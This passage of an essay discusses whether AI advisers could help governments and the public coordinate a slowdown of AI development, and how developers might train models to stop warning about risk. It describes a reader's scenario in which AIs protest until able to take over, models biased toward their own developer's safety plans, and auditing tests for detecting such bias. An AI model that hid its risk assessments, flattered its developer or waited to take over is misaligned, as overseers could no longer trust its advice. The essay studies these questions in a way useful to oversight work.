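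Goldhaber describes two ways this could happen. In the first, members of the public consult their own AI advisers and learn that they stand to lose from a race to superintelligence. Each also realises that everyone else is getting similar advice. People who had kept their doubts private then speak up because they expect others to agree, which he calls a preference cascade. In the second, governments use AI advisers to understand the situation they share. His example is rivals who each have a reason to sabotage the other's AI systems before the other gains a decisive advantage. If both understand this, and each knows that the other does, they are less likely to attack by mistake and may agree on hardware and institutions that reveal cheating.

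The first story assumes that public agreement would stop the companies. Such agreement might pressure elected governments, but legislation takes time, and the people who control the laboratories could disagree with the public. The second story requires less agreement, since a few governments control most of what matters. But those governments have more reason to distrust each other's technology, and Chinese officials, for example, are unlikely to rely on an AI adviser built in California.

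Two governments may not have to agree on whose AI is wiser, because each could have its own AI adviser check a draft agreement for ways the other side might cheat. This is a weaker condition than Goldhaber's, but it works only for agreements whose terms each side can check. It would not settle a dispute about how dangerous the next model is.

Disagreement between advisers could make matters worse. Goldhaber warns in *Good AI Epistemics as an Offramp from the Intelligence Explosion* that some groups may listen to cautious models while others race ahead, which would turn a stag hunt into a prisoner's dilemma. He suggests debates and new scientific institutions to bring the views together. He also worries that building trustworthy advisers may take much longer than building smarter ones.

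Dai asked Goldhaber whether AIs could reason well in fields with little data without becoming more capable in general. Goldhaber suggested collecting better feedback on reasoning that is hard to score, or building software around existing models to make up for their weaknesses. Either would take sustained effort, so the work would probably have to begin well before the window opens.

Some evidence suggests that a trusted source can change minds by confirming what others have already said. Mowshowitz complains that many people revised their forecasts only after METR's report on Anthropic, although Anthropic and OpenAI had been describing the same acceleration for months. He thinks they should have believed the companies. But people had a reason to wait, since companies gain from making their products sound powerful. An AI adviser with a reputation for independence like METR's might also get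 people to act on a familiar warning. They would be less likely to act on it if the adviser belonged to one of the competitors.

### Training away the warning

AI companies have a strong motive to prevent their models from recommending a slowdown. Goldhaber expects them to have an incentive to train away concerns that AIs might have about AI development. One of Dai's readers feared that developers would use reinforcement learning, which rewards some answers and penalises others, to bias their models heavily against accurate assessments of the risk, and would succeed.

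A model may stop warning about AI within a few rounds of training, even though no one at the company decided that it should. The company may tell the people who rate the model's answers to mark down moralising, and some of them may count every warning about AI as moralising. Or the company may reward the model for finishing research tasks, so that it learns not to interrupt them with doubts.

Dai thinks companies could easily train their AIs out of refusing to do AI research. They may have somewhat less reason to train out warnings, because a model that gives a warning and then does the work hinders them much less than one that refuses. Suppressing warnings could also harm a company, because a model that has learned to play down the danger may give it bad advice about safeguards too.

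In the same reader's picture of how AIs might resist, developers keep training the protests away until AIs are able to take over, and only have to stop then. If he is right, AIs would be most candid about the danger after the window had closed, and during the window people would be listening to advisers that had learned to keep quiet about it.

People could try to detect this by asking models directly. Another of Dai's readers imagined asking "GPT6", "Should we slow down progress toward AGI?" (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that matches people at most intellectual work.) The reader also imagined the reply, so it is no evidence of what a real model would say. A real reply would be hard to interpret, because a model might recommend slowing down after weighing the risks, after reading many essays that recommend it, or because the question seemed to invite a yes.

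An auditor would learn more from comparing a model's answers than from any single answer. The auditor could ask the model the same questions before and after the company trains it on human ratings, and see whether its estimates of danger fall while its other forecasts stay the same. The auditor could also show the model the same safety plan twice, attributing it once to the model's own developer and once to a competitor. If the model finds fewer faults when the plan is attributed to its developer, its advice to that developer is suspect. The first test would require the company to give the auditor access to an earlier version of the model.

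Campaigners could also bias an adviser towards a pause. Goldhaber insists that nobody should build AI advisers to promote a particular policy, because an adviser that repeats a scripted answer loses the trust that made it useful. If a safety group trained an AI to recommend a pause, everyone else could easily ignore its advice, even if a pause were the right choice.

### Warnings in 2026

The attack on Hugging Face in July led to some changes. OpenAI says that the time its researchers spent on safety and alignment grew by 77% between January and September, through new hires and transfers, and that growth picked up significantly after it responded to the attack. No other major research area at OpenAI grew by as much in absolute terms. OpenAI's use of AI agents also rose quickly, and in October the median researcher used $2,400 worth a day at list prices, 62% more than in September. These figures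 don't show how much of that AI labour went to safety, and Cotra notes that no company has committed to a fixed share.

In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on all the leading laboratories to slow down together. The Indian Express describes this as a response to several hacking incidents involving AI agents. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported the call, while Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and President Trump opposed it. Anthropic finished training two more internal models, one in August or September and the other in September or October.

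This is roughly what we would expect in a stag hunt. A company can sincerely prefer a joint slowdown but continue in the meantime because it doesn't expect its rivals to stop. A company that wanted credit for caution without slowing down would act the same way, and outsiders can't easily tell the two apart. A verified agreement would let the sincere company stop safely and would hold the insincere one to its word.

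In both cases people were reacting to attacks that had already happened. Strategic advice has to persuade people earlier, when the only evidence may be a forecast. METR's November report is closer to this, because it describes a trend whose worst consequences are still to come. It led many people to expect powerful AI sooner, but they give up far less by changing a forecast than by stopping a training run.

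Anthropic's early-warning threshold is a better test of whether a laboratory acts on a forecast, because the company described its response in advance. According to Rodriguez, by the time Anthropic reaches the threshold, it plans to have taken specific steps to make its AI harder to steal and to monitor everything that happens inside its AI development. Cotra interprets METR's report to mean that Anthropic has already crossed the threshold, in which case those steps are already due.
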